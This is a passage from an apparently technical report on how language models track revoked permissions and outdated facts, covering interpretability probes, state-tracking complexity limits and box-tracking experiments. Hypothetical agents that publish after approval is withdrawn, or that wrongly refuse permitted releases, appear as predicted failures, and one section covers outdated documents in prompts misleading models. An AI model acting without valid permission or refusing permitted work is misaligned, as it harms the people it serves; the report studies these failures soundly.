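Othello is a nearly pure case of new facts replacing old ones. Every move flips at least one of the opponent's discs, so "this square is white" can become outdated many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent for a version whose training data excluded all games that began with just one of the four possible opening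 moves.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with more than 25 percent in an untrained network. Their linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear representation in the same network by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A search for revoked permissions could fail in the same way if researchers chose labels that don't match how the model organises the information.

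Othello is still an unusually favourable case. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so nearly every prediction tests whether the network has kept track of the board. The network sees every move that changes the board, and it can work through the full list of moves again at each turn. By contrast, a permission may go unmentioned for hours before a request depends on it, and someone may have withdrawn it without telling the agent.

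Training can also produce a representation of uncertainty about a hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence, then used linear regression to look for those beliefs in the activations. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression closely reproduced it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern disappeared.

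A second process tested whether transformers keep only what they need for the next prediction. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore kept distinctions that did not help predict the next token but would help predict later tokens in the same sequence, which the training score also covered.

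More recent work uses text that is closer to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text whose wording depended on a hidden variable with eight possible values. The model's activations linearly encoded a noisy version of the ideal belief about the variable. A comparison model that had seen all eight values, but not the pattern by which one followed another, did almost as well, with an $R^2$ about 0.08 lower. Most of the encoded information could therefore come from clues in the recent text, and only a small part from knowledge of how the variable changes. Text about a permission may lack such clues, because ordinary messages about a release read the same whether or not its approval still stands.

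### Reasons why training might leave a gap

An agent that sees its complete history can work out the current status when asked, so keeping a running record earns it no clear extra reward. The box-tracking experiments by Tang and colleagues are consistent with this. Lacking a running record matters little while the history is available, but an agent that has learned to rely on rereading may do badly when it has to depend on its own notes.

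Training may also do little to teach a model to store information before it is needed. *Latent learning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) argues that current machine-learning systems are poor at learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. It connects this weakness to agents' trouble navigating to new goals and to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B. In the paper's experiments, retrieving the relevant earlier experience helped. The argument is mainly about what a model absorbs into its weights, so it applies only by analogy to notes written during a task.

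Much depends on whether training episodes last long enough for forgotten information to matter. In world B, the administrator's direct grant makes no difference at first. If episodes usually end before anyone revokes the manager's permission, an agent that omits the grant from its notes scores as well as one that records it. If episodes continue through the revocation and a later request, the omission lowers the agent's reward. Shai and colleagues' transformers kept distinctions they would need later because their training sequences continued long enough for those distinctions to matter.

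Revocations may also be rare in the training data. Suppose that one episode in a thousand contains a revocation that affects the right action, and that each correct episode earns one point. An agent that ignores every revocation but does everything else perfectly still gets 99.9 percent of the points. Larger scale helps by providing more examples, since ten million such episodes would include 10,000 relevant revocations. This is one version of the argument that general learning eventually overtakes hand-built structure. But handling revocations correctly would still add only 0.1 percent of the total reward.

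Developers could increase that share by including more revocations or by penalizing unauthorized effects more heavily. With a penalty of 100 points, ignoring the one revocation in a thousand episodes would lower the average score per episode by about 0.1 points, as much as failing one ordinary task in ten. Either change would count as targeted training. If the scoring program treated an unauthorized publication as a success, neither change would work, because more training would strengthen the habit of publishing without permission.

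### How much can a model work out in one pass?

A model may be unable to work out the current status in a single pass, even with the complete log and a strong incentive to use it. A transformer applies the same number of layers however long the log is, and each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer log does not allow more sequential steps.

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their size grows at most polynomially with the input length and their gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. Standard formal models of transformers can solve only problems in this class. The class NC¹ uses simpler gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC⁰.

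Suppose that five employees each hold an access card, and one of the cards opens the release server. The log contains a long series of exchanges such as "Ann and Ben swap cards", and the question at the end is who can open the server. A person reading in order needs to remember only one name. But the effect of each swap depends on who held the cards before it, so looking up the latest message about Ann is not enough. This is a form of composing permutations of five items, which is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for logs of every length in one pass. (With four cards or fewer, the problem is within TC⁰.)

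*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4, Mamba and similar state-space models have much the same limit, even though they are recurrent and carry a state from one token to the next. To make training fast, their designers restricted the state update to a linear form that a computer can evaluate for many tokens in parallel, and that restriction keeps these models within TC⁰ as well.

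The limit depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which was still unproved in August 2026. Complexity theory is moving quickly, however. In November, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reported Anthropic's computer-checked proof of another long-standing separation. That result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials, and it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the two classes are equal, this argument for a limit fails, although training still might not find the circuits that solve the problem.

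The theorem is also about logs of unlimited length, and a deeper model can handle longer logs, for example by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Sixty-four swaps would take six rounds and a thousand would take ten, so doubling the length adds only one round. Experiments on permutations can test whether trained models find such a method.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for its next pass. In the card problem, the model can keep a running record of who holds the server card after every swap, which makes each step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. However, this only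 helps if the model writes the record, and if the surrounding program discards the reasoning after the turn, the model has to start again next time.

Newer recurrent designs such as DeltaProduct change how the memory is updated. A memory could record who holds the server card as five numbers, one per employee, with a 1 for the holder and a 0 for everyone else. When Ann and Ben exchange cards, their two numbers must swap. Mamba's update can shrink each stored number and add new input to it, but it can't swap two numbers. DeltaProduct allows updates that mix the stored numbers, including reflections, and swapping two numbers is a reflection. In principle, such designs can follow the cards through a log of any length without written reasoning. Their state still has a fixed size, so the memory bounds for delegated permissions apply to them too.

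Most forms of revocation don't require this kind of tracking.

| Change | What the agent must work out from the log | Does it need many successive steps? |
|---|---|---|
| One person grants and withdraws a named permission | Which valid message about it came last | No |
| A permission expires | Whether its end date has passed | No |
| Several people can approve independently | Whether anyone's latest message is an approval | No |
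| People pass permissions on | Whether surviving grants connect the owner to the agent | Only if the chains can become long |
| Roles or cards repeatedly change hands | The combined effect of all exchanges in order | Yes, in the worst case |

The chain of grants in world A has only two links, so a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth to follow it. The release agent's ordinary case is even easier, so the fixed-depth limit can't explain a failure in either case. The limit also doesn't explain why four open-weight models scored near zero when Choi and colleagues made them answer immediately from complete logs, because it doesn't rule out success on logs of any particular length.

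## What happens inside a language model when something is removed?

When an owner withdraws an approval, the approval stays in the log. A model that rereads the log, like the second release agent, has to infer that the later message cancels the earlier one. Tang and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which someone takes an object out of a box. They found that the models mark the object as removed but mostly ignore which box it came from.

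### Seven boxes

The experiments use a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023), which Kim and Schuster designed because earlier tests allowed shortcuts. In one such test (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), a probe seemed to read the contents of laboratory beakers from a model's activations about 75 percent of the time. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6 percent of the cases the beaker either still had its original contents or was empty, so the answer required little tracking. In the other cases the probe was right only 3.1 percent of the time.

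In the boxes task, a story lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 changes. The model has to complete a sentence about one box. For example:

*The cup is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the coin and the ribbon are in Box 2, the lamp is in Box 3, the spoon is in Box 4, the map is in Box 5, the candle is in Box 6. Put the whistle into Box 4. Remove the ribbon from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 3 to Box 4. Box 4 contains the …*

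The right answer is the spoon, the whistle and the lamp. If the last sentence were about Box 2, the answer would be only the coin.

The program that writes the stories allows only valid changes, so nobody removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. Each kind of object also appears only once, so two boxes never both contain a ribbon.

In 2023, GPT-3 mostly repeated a box's original contents and ignored later changes. A GPT-3.5 model trained partly on computer code did better. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases.

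### Gathering the contents at the end

Tang and colleagues studied three models with downloadable weights, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Probes on CodeLlama's activations just before the answer decoded the contents of the queried box far more accurately than the locations of all the objects. A third set of probes detected whether the story had mentioned an object. The model therefore had some information about all the objects, but apparently not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

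The model might instead update its representation of each box as it reads about a change, and store the result at that point in the text. Probes trained on the box numbers within the descriptions of changes found little evidence of this. Their accuracy in CodeLlama was 88 percent, but this is misleading because most objects in a story are not in the box in question. The probes detected only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted to be in it were there. For the queried box just before the answer, these figures were 63 and 57 percent.

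The evidence suggests that the model collects the relevant parts of the story in parallel when the question comes, without going through the changes one by one. If it worked through the changes in order once it knew which box mattered, with earlier layers handling earlier changes, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order.

Experiments on other models are consistent with this, though they also show that a powerful probe can easily mislead. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe that read Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of one sentence located the objects correctly 42 percent of the time. A more elaborate decoder, which kept its own estimates from sentence to sentence and had a built-in rule that carried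 objects move with their carriers, reached 98 percent. But it did just as well when given only the model's initial encoding of the words in each sentence, before the model had combined them with the rest of the story. The decoder could track the objects itself, so its success doesn't show that Qwen tracked them.

### A mark on the removed object

A model that gathers everything relevant to Box 2 will find both the coin and the ribbon, so it needs a way to leave out the ribbon. Tang and colleagues first compared the model's scores for possible next words, known as logits, in stories with and without a sentence removing an object. In CodeLlama, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story but raised the removed object's score much less, so its score fell behind theirs.

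The same thing happened, to a smaller degree, when an item was removed from a different box than the one in the question. Suppose the ribbon is removed from Box 2 and the question is about Box 4. The removal shouldn't affect the answer, since the ribbon was never in Box 4, but the model still held the ribbon's score down. This suggested that the model was suppressing the ribbon for every box.

To find where the model records the removal, Tang and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of the 700 combinations of an object and a box. Each probe classified the object as never in the box, in it now, or removed from it. In "Remove the ribbon from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at the word "ribbon" and at the number "2". The signal at the number was more accurate at first but weakened as the story went on, while the signal at the object stayed steady.

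To find out which signal the model uses, they erased each in turn. If $h$ is the model's activation at one word and $P$ projects onto the directions that the probe reads, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - Ph.$$

The probe can then no longer distinguish the three states, but the rest of the activation is unchanged. Tang and colleagues made this edit in one layer at a time, let the model continue, and checked whether it now named the removed object along with the others in the box.

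Erasing the signal at the word "ribbon" in an early layer brought the ribbon back into the answer. Erasing it at the number "2", or pushing the activation there towards "present", did not. So the activations contained the information that the ribbon had left Box 2 in particular, but the model used a mark on the ribbon itself that means only "removed". Tang and colleagues call this mark a remove tag.

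When the whistle is added to Box 4, the signal that it is in that box has its clearest effect at the box number. Erasing that signal there can make CodeLlama leave out the whistle while still naming the spoon. The model therefore links an addition to a particular box but represents a removal as a fact about the object.

The tag partly meets this report's definition of an explicit representation, because observers can read it and altering it changes behaviour. But it represents the removal event rather than the object's current status, which may differ. The difference doesn't matter in the original boxes task. The story has only one ribbon and no invalid removals, so suppressing the ribbon everywhere gives the right answer unless someone puts it back. The same may be true of much ordinary text, in which case training on it would do little to teach a model anything more precise, although Tang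 and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

If removal acts on the object everywhere, the model should make mistakes when the box matters or when the object returns. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object and, in those stories, how often erasing the tag in the best single layer brought the object back.

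| Situation | Wrongly left out, 13B | Wrongly left out, 70B | Restored by erasing the tag, 13B | Restored by erasing the tag, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and someone removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

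The questions were about Box 3 in the first two situations and Box 0 in the third. A general tendency to leave out objects is unlikely to explain CodeLlama's first result, because its answers included 83 percent of the objects that belonged in the box after a single valid removal, compared with 50 percent after a removal from the wrong box.

The first situation is the least clear-cut, though, because a person who hears "remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably think that the speaker got the number wrong and wants the hat gone. In the situation with two pills, the instruction is valid and names the box, so the other pill should clearly stay where it is.

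Erasing the tag helped in most of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag was the main cause. It helped CodeLlama much less when the object came back. To answer correctly there, the model also has to recognise that the peach's return came after its removal, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order. (The 50 percent for the larger model rests on about three stories, because it made so few mistakes.)

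### What the larger model's results say about scale

Llama-3.1-70B did better than CodeLlama-13B in all three situations, and it almost never overlooked an object that someone had put back. This gives some support to the view that scale will solve the problem, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale because the models differ in other ways too. CodeLlama-13B is a specialised code model based on Llama 2, while Llama-3.1-70B belongs to a later generation with different training.

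Training on code is a plausible influence. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeated the boxes task on the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families and concluded that code training helps. But CodeLlama did worse despite extensive additional code training, so a simple lack of code can't explain its result. Code training also doesn't seem to cause the remove tag, because Tang and colleagues saw the same suppression of objects removed from other boxes in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which they class as models without code pretraining. They did not see it in Llama-2-7B.

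The pattern of improvement is consistent with a model that had become much better at prioritizing the latest mention of an object, but only somewhat better at limiting a removal to one box. When someone puts the peach back, the latest sentence about the peach gives the right answer. In the other two situations, the latest sentence about the object is a removal that applies to a different box. In interventions on the 70B model, the effective tag was also on the object, so the additional scale and training had not replaced the mechanism.

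Comparing models of different sizes from the same family is a fairer test of scale. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short, natural-sounding stories in which people move objects. Models had to give a higher probability to the object's correct final location than to a wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. Human readers, who had limited time and couldn't look back at the story, scored 79 percent on a similar task, and two models of about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect.

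This is good evidence that scale helps models follow changes of location. It isn't direct evidence about the two pills, because the stories contain no removals and the object's last move always determines the answer. To find out whether scale also helps models learn to limit a removal to the right box, someone would need to run the pill test on a family of models of different sizes, such as Pythia.

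### Models that learn to track every step

A model can learn to compute the current state at every step, at least when it is trained directly on that task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, with the full arrangement required after every step. This task is essentially the access-card problem from earlier.

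They consistently learned one of two methods. In the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, so that the stretch of history it has covered doubles with each layer. Let $C_0(t)$ be the single rearrangement at step $t$, and $C_l(t)$ the combined rearrangement that the model holds at that position after layer $l$. Each layer joins two neighbouring stretches of equal length:

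$$C_l(t) = C_{l-1}\!\left(t - 2^{l-1}\right)\, C_{l-1}(t),$$

where writing rearrangements side by side means carrying them out from left to right. After one layer, the position for step 8 holds the combined effect of steps 7 and 8. After two layers it covers steps 5 to 8, and after three it covers all eight, which gives the current arrangement. Seven such layers are enough for 100 steps.

The other method, the parity-associative algorithm, begins with a shortcut. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes. By counting the odd rearrangements so far, a model can compute in its early layers whether the current arrangement is even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects. The model then finds the right one among the rest by combining neighbouring steps as before. Models that used this shortcut generally performed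 less well on sequences longer than those in training.

Li, Guo and Andreas identified the methods partly by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at different layers and measured how long a stretch they had to restore to bring back the original answer. That length grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the stretch covered. They caution that these patterns are consistent with the algorithms but don't prove that the models follow the algorithms exactly.

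Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more, and sometimes reordering the same training examples changed the outcome. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, but they switched to the one with the shortcut after preliminary training on the even-or-odd question.

These results differ from those of Tang and colleagues for at least two reasons. Li, Guo and Andreas graded the arrangement after every step, so their models needed the current arrangement each time. The models in the boxes experiments were trained on general text and were asked one question at the end, so nothing required them to keep all seven boxes up to date.

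The tasks also require different work. The boxes story names every object that can appear in the answer, so a model can find the likely objects and suppress the wrong ones. Tang and colleagues suspect this is why the models don't track the changes step by step. A model can't solve the rearrangement task by copying the right word, because the answer depends on all the steps combined.

Grading every step also gives a model a lot of feedback. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar task as computer code, in which print commands occasionally reveal the current state and the model is trained to predict the next token. Some recurrent networks learned the task in this form, but transformers still failed. An agent's ordinary training is closer to this setup, since few logs include a complete list of valid permissions after every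 message.

Training directly on the boxes task gave good but narrow results. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a much smaller model than GPT-3, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on new stories of the same kind. When trained only on stories with at most two changes, it was still right in more than 45 percent of longer ones. But when the test stories also used different wording from the training stories, it did no better than a simple guessing rule.

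### Newer models and written reasoning

The models in the removal study are old by current standards, and they had to answer without seeing examples of the task or writing out any reasoning. Examples can make a large difference. After one change to the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right contents 29 percent of the time without instructions or examples and 91 percent of the time with two worked examples. The signs of suppression remained in most of the models that Tang and colleagues checked with examples, but the failure rates in the three situations might well be lower with a better prompt.

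No one appears to have published a repeat of the three removal tests on recent models, with or without reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which tests four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each problem makes between eight and 64,000 changes to a set of variables. All four models did well when each change just assigned a variable a new value, which is the simplest form of supersession. When changes calculated a variable's new value from its old one or swapped values between variables, accuracy fell to chance as the input grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

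So current models are good at replacing a named value, and the problems they still fail on are long chains in which each step depends on the one before. The benchmark doesn't test whether removing a value from one place wrongly affects the same value elsewhere. The permission tests by Choi and colleagues provide some evidence on this. GPT-5.6 solved nearly all the matched pairs when it had the full history. Those pairs require a model to recognize that one grant still holds after another has ended, so GPT-5.6 evidently didn't treat revoking one permission as revoking all similar ones. Its few errors were wrongful refusals, which is consistent with a remove tag, but there were too few to indicate a cause.

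Written reasoning could help because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the signal at the box number weakens over a long story, and reasoning breaks the story into shorter stretches. If a model writes "Box 3 still contains a pill" straight after the removal, it can later rely on that sentence instead of working out the scope of the removal again. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the two pills.

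### The same failures with permissions

If a model handles revocations the way CodeLlama handles removals, the release agent would fail in three corresponding ways. These are predictions, because none of the box experiments involved permissions.

- The manager revokes Ben's permission to publish, although Ben never had one. The agent stops publishing too, because it has marked "publish" as withdrawn.
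- The agent may publish to both a test server and the production servers. The manager revokes the permission for the test server, and the agent also refuses to publish to production.
- The manager withdraws the agent's approval on Tuesday and renews it on Wednesday. The agent continues to refuse.

The larger model's results suggest that more capable models may largely stop making the third mistake but still make the second. The second mistake is also the most likely to matter in practice, because organisations routinely grant the same right over several systems or through several people.

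In all three cases the agent wrongly refuses, so none causes an unauthorized effect. Such an agent would get a perfect score on a test that only revokes permissions and checks whether the agent stops. Pair accuracy would show the problem, as long as some pairs include a revocation that leaves the requested permission intact.

The same mechanism could fail more dangerously if a revocation doesn't name what it revokes. The effective tag sits on the word for the removed object, and a message such as "everything I approved yesterday is off" contains no word for publishing. Kim and Schuster tested a similar case, using instructions to move "the contents" of a box without listing them. Even after T5 was trained on such stories, almost all of its mistakes were in cases where it had to work out what the instruction referred to. An agent with the same weakness might fail to connect the manager's message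 with Monday's approval, and publish.

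## Do a model's activations show that a fact or permission is out of date?

The remove tag appears when a story reports a removal, but information can also go out of date without a report. A model whose training data ends in September 2022 may say that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania, which was true then and is false now. The outdated fact is in the model's weights, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The release agent's transcript, by contrast, contains both Monday's "version 7" and Tuesday's "version 8", so the model has the information it needs to work out which is current. Researchers have looked for signs of outdatedness in both situations.

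### Facts that changed after training

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect facts that had changed since a model's training cutoff. They used facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, because these change often and the public database Wikidata records the dates. A fact counted as drifted if its answer in April 2026 differed from the one at the cutoff. The dataset has 3,511 questions about who held a position in a particular year, covering 1,342 facts.

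The six models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and had two to nine billion parameters. The probe read a model's activations as the model began its answer. Elbadry and colleagues tested the probe on facts that were not in its training data. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because the probe could otherwise have predicted many of the labels from the year.

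The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across models. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen drifted case higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that measure a model's confidence or predict whether its answer is correct averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A model can therefore give an outdated answer confidently even though its activations differ from those for unchanged facts.

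The probe might have detected only that the model was giving an old name. To check this, Elbadry and colleagues used questions where the model gave an old name although the fact had not changed since the cutoff. For example, a model might say that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp already owned it. In all six models, the probe's average score was negative for these answers and positive for old names when the fact had changed since the cutoff.

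A second probe was applied only to wrong answers about drifted facts. It separated names of people or companies that had left the position before the cutoff from names that matched nobody in the records, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. This suggests that activations differ between recalling an old answer and inventing one, but the samples were small. Qwen gave only 18 outdated answers in the entire dataset, and Llama-2 gave 190. Some of the apparently invented names may also have been correct for an earlier period that Wikidata doesn't list.

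### How could a model signal a change it never read about?

The weights can't contain news from after training, but they can contain reasons to expect a change. If a position changed hands $\rho$ times a year before the cutoff, a simple estimate of the chance that it has changed again after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\rho t},$$

the same formula as for the release agent's ageing approval. This estimate uses nothing from inside the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the questions where it could be applied. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so past rates of change explain part of its success but not all. For facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the formula can't rank one above another, and the probe still reached 0.78.

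Training text may contain other clues, such as a term of office about to end or an owner looking for a buyer. The probe did best on facts whose holders often appear near dates in a large public text collection. This fits this explanation, although none of the six models was trained on exactly that collection. Removing date words from the questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the probe was not relying mainly on those words.

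Activations also carry information about whether a kind of fact can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell changeable facts from permanent ones that also have several correct answers, such as a country's neighbours. The probes were right 74 to 88 percent of the time on kinds of fact they had not seen, compared with 60 percent for a classifier that used only the wording. Detecting which kinds of fact can change can't fully explain the drift probe's results, because that probe also worked within each of its four kinds of fact.

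Another possibility is that some models were trained on text about the changes. Elbadry and colleagues assume a training cutoff of June 2024 for Qwen2.5, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) notes that Qwen2.5's developers have not published an exact date.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. They gave two models the same questions about facts that changed between the models' cutoffs, and the model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher drift score. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for that model's cutoff, so two classifiers given only the text of the questions could also have learned to give different scores. One of these comparisons also used 985 questions, although only a fifth of the dataset, about 700 questions, was held out for testing. Unless the probes were retrained in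 rotation, as in another of the paper's tests, the comparison must have included facts the probes were trained on.

On the most cautious reading, the probe detects facts that are likely to have changed by now. That would still be useful, because an agent that isn't told about a change can only estimate whether one has happened. In a simulation where a program could look up 20 percent of the answers, choosing them by drift score caught 63 percent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 percent for the formula. However, a program that reads activations and triggers lookups is architectural support, and its success doesn't show that the model itself acts on the signal.

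### An outdated document in the prompt

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests models on prompts that contain a genuine but outdated document, when the model may already have the right answer in its weights. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of earlier guidance or practice in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. The outdated documents often led models to abandon correct answers they had given without them.

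They also trained a linear probe on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would give the current or the outdated answer without help from a document. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a classifier given only the text.

| Model and subject | Items | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, law | 36 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
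| Qwen2.5-7B, software | 17 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, platform rules | 12 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 81 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

These results are mixed and the samples are small. The highest score comes from 12 items, and in law the probe did worse than guessing. The probe also predicted the model's own answer, not the status of the document. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the results "do not by themselves establish explicit recognition of which answer is timely".

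To find which layers the outdated document affected, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. They measured how far the document lowered the current answer's score relative to the outdated answer's. The drop occurred mainly in the later layers. In Qwen it averaged 0.01 in the first half of the layers and 1.38 in the second half, and in Llama it averaged 0.17 and 1.90.

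But the size of this late drop did not predict which answers were wrong. Stronger instructions to follow the document raised Llama's error rate from 30 to 66 percent, while the drop hardly changed. Replacing the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a run without the document switched the model's preference to the current answer in only one of 39 Qwen cases and two of 37 Llama cases.

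An intervention on dates worked much better. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B the same old guidance but dated the question either before or after the guidance was replaced. Swapping the activations at the question's date reversed the models' preferences, while the same swap at the document's date did almost nothing. At the first layer, this swap is little different from editing the date in the prompt. The more informative result is that most of the effect later reached the end of the prompt, where the model selects its answer, and that attention carried much of it there. Some of the same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers.

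This is good evidence that large models can compute whether guidance applies on a given date and use the result. But it covers at most 20 items per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer at both dates.

### Old and new values in the same conversation

In a standard transformer language model, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the text before it, so a later message can't change the activations at an earlier one. If a message on Monday mentions "version 7", the activations at those words are the same whether or not a message on Tuesday announces a new version. Any sign that version 7 is outdated must appear in the activations at Tuesday's message or later.

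*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested whether the activations of eight models show which value is current, using conversations in which users change the details of a request. At the points where the user stated the old and new values, probes could identify each one, with 87 to 94 percent accuracy when choosing between the two. Just before the model acted, however, a probe for which value currently applied was right only 51 to 59 percent of the time on matched conversations. More complex probes did no better. Yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama chose correctly in both conversations in 72 percent of the matched pairs, so it must have worked out the current value in some way that the probe did not detect.

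Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked models for the current value of a preference that had changed several times. Even when the models answered with an old value, a probe on the final layer gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the average was 3 to 6 percent.

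The timing of the two probes may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues read the activations after a question had named the preference, while Dokme and Heck read them before the model had chosen which detail to write next. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the detail, their probe's accuracy in identifying its value rose from 18–31 percent to 62–94 percent. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather information about a box's contents only once the question names the box.

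A model also relies less on an old message when its information is out of date. Dokme and Heck blocked later words from attending to the place where a user had stated a value. This reduced the model's preference for that value by 14.7 log-probability units on average when the value was still current, and by 6.3 when a later message had replaced it. The old statement therefore still had some influence after the update.

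Guo and colleagues traced some of Qwen's errors to how it selects information. They replaced parts of the model's internal state in failed runs with the corresponding parts from matched successful runs. Replacing the late layers closed 78 percent of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value, while replacing the early and middle layers did not help. Replacing the attention keys of the old values, which help determine how much attention those values receive, closed 49 percent of the gap. In these failures the current value was still available, but the model attended too much to the old ones.

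Removing an outdated message just before the model answers may not remove its influence. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes tests with statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday" that later text overrides. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the old statement made no difference, because the activations at later words, including the correction, already contained the old value.

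### Reading a signal and using it

A probe can succeed because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For the release agent, researchers would give each permission name a random label, "live" or "withdrawn", and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

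If the two accuracies are similar, the original result may show only that the probe can memorise names. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), six probes for the colours of objects seemed to succeed, with the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 82 percent of the time. Control probes did as well or better, but there were only about eight colours, so ten predictions could include them all.

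A probe can pass a control task and still detect a real property other than the intended one. The drift probe, for example, could be detecting how often the holder of a position changes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether models saw benchmark questions in training, therefore also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text. Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with a formula based on past changes, but they report no control task with random labels.

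Even when a probe passes every such check, an intervention is needed to show that the model uses the information the probe reads, as erasing the remove tag did. Elbadry and colleagues intervened on a direction in the activations that had almost no overlap with the one their probe reads. Removing it changed none of Llama-2's answers and fewer than 10 percent of the other tested models' answers. They conclude that models store the result of weighing past and present office-holders but don't use it when they answer. Whether models use the drift signal that the probe reads is still an open question.

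### Probes of permission status

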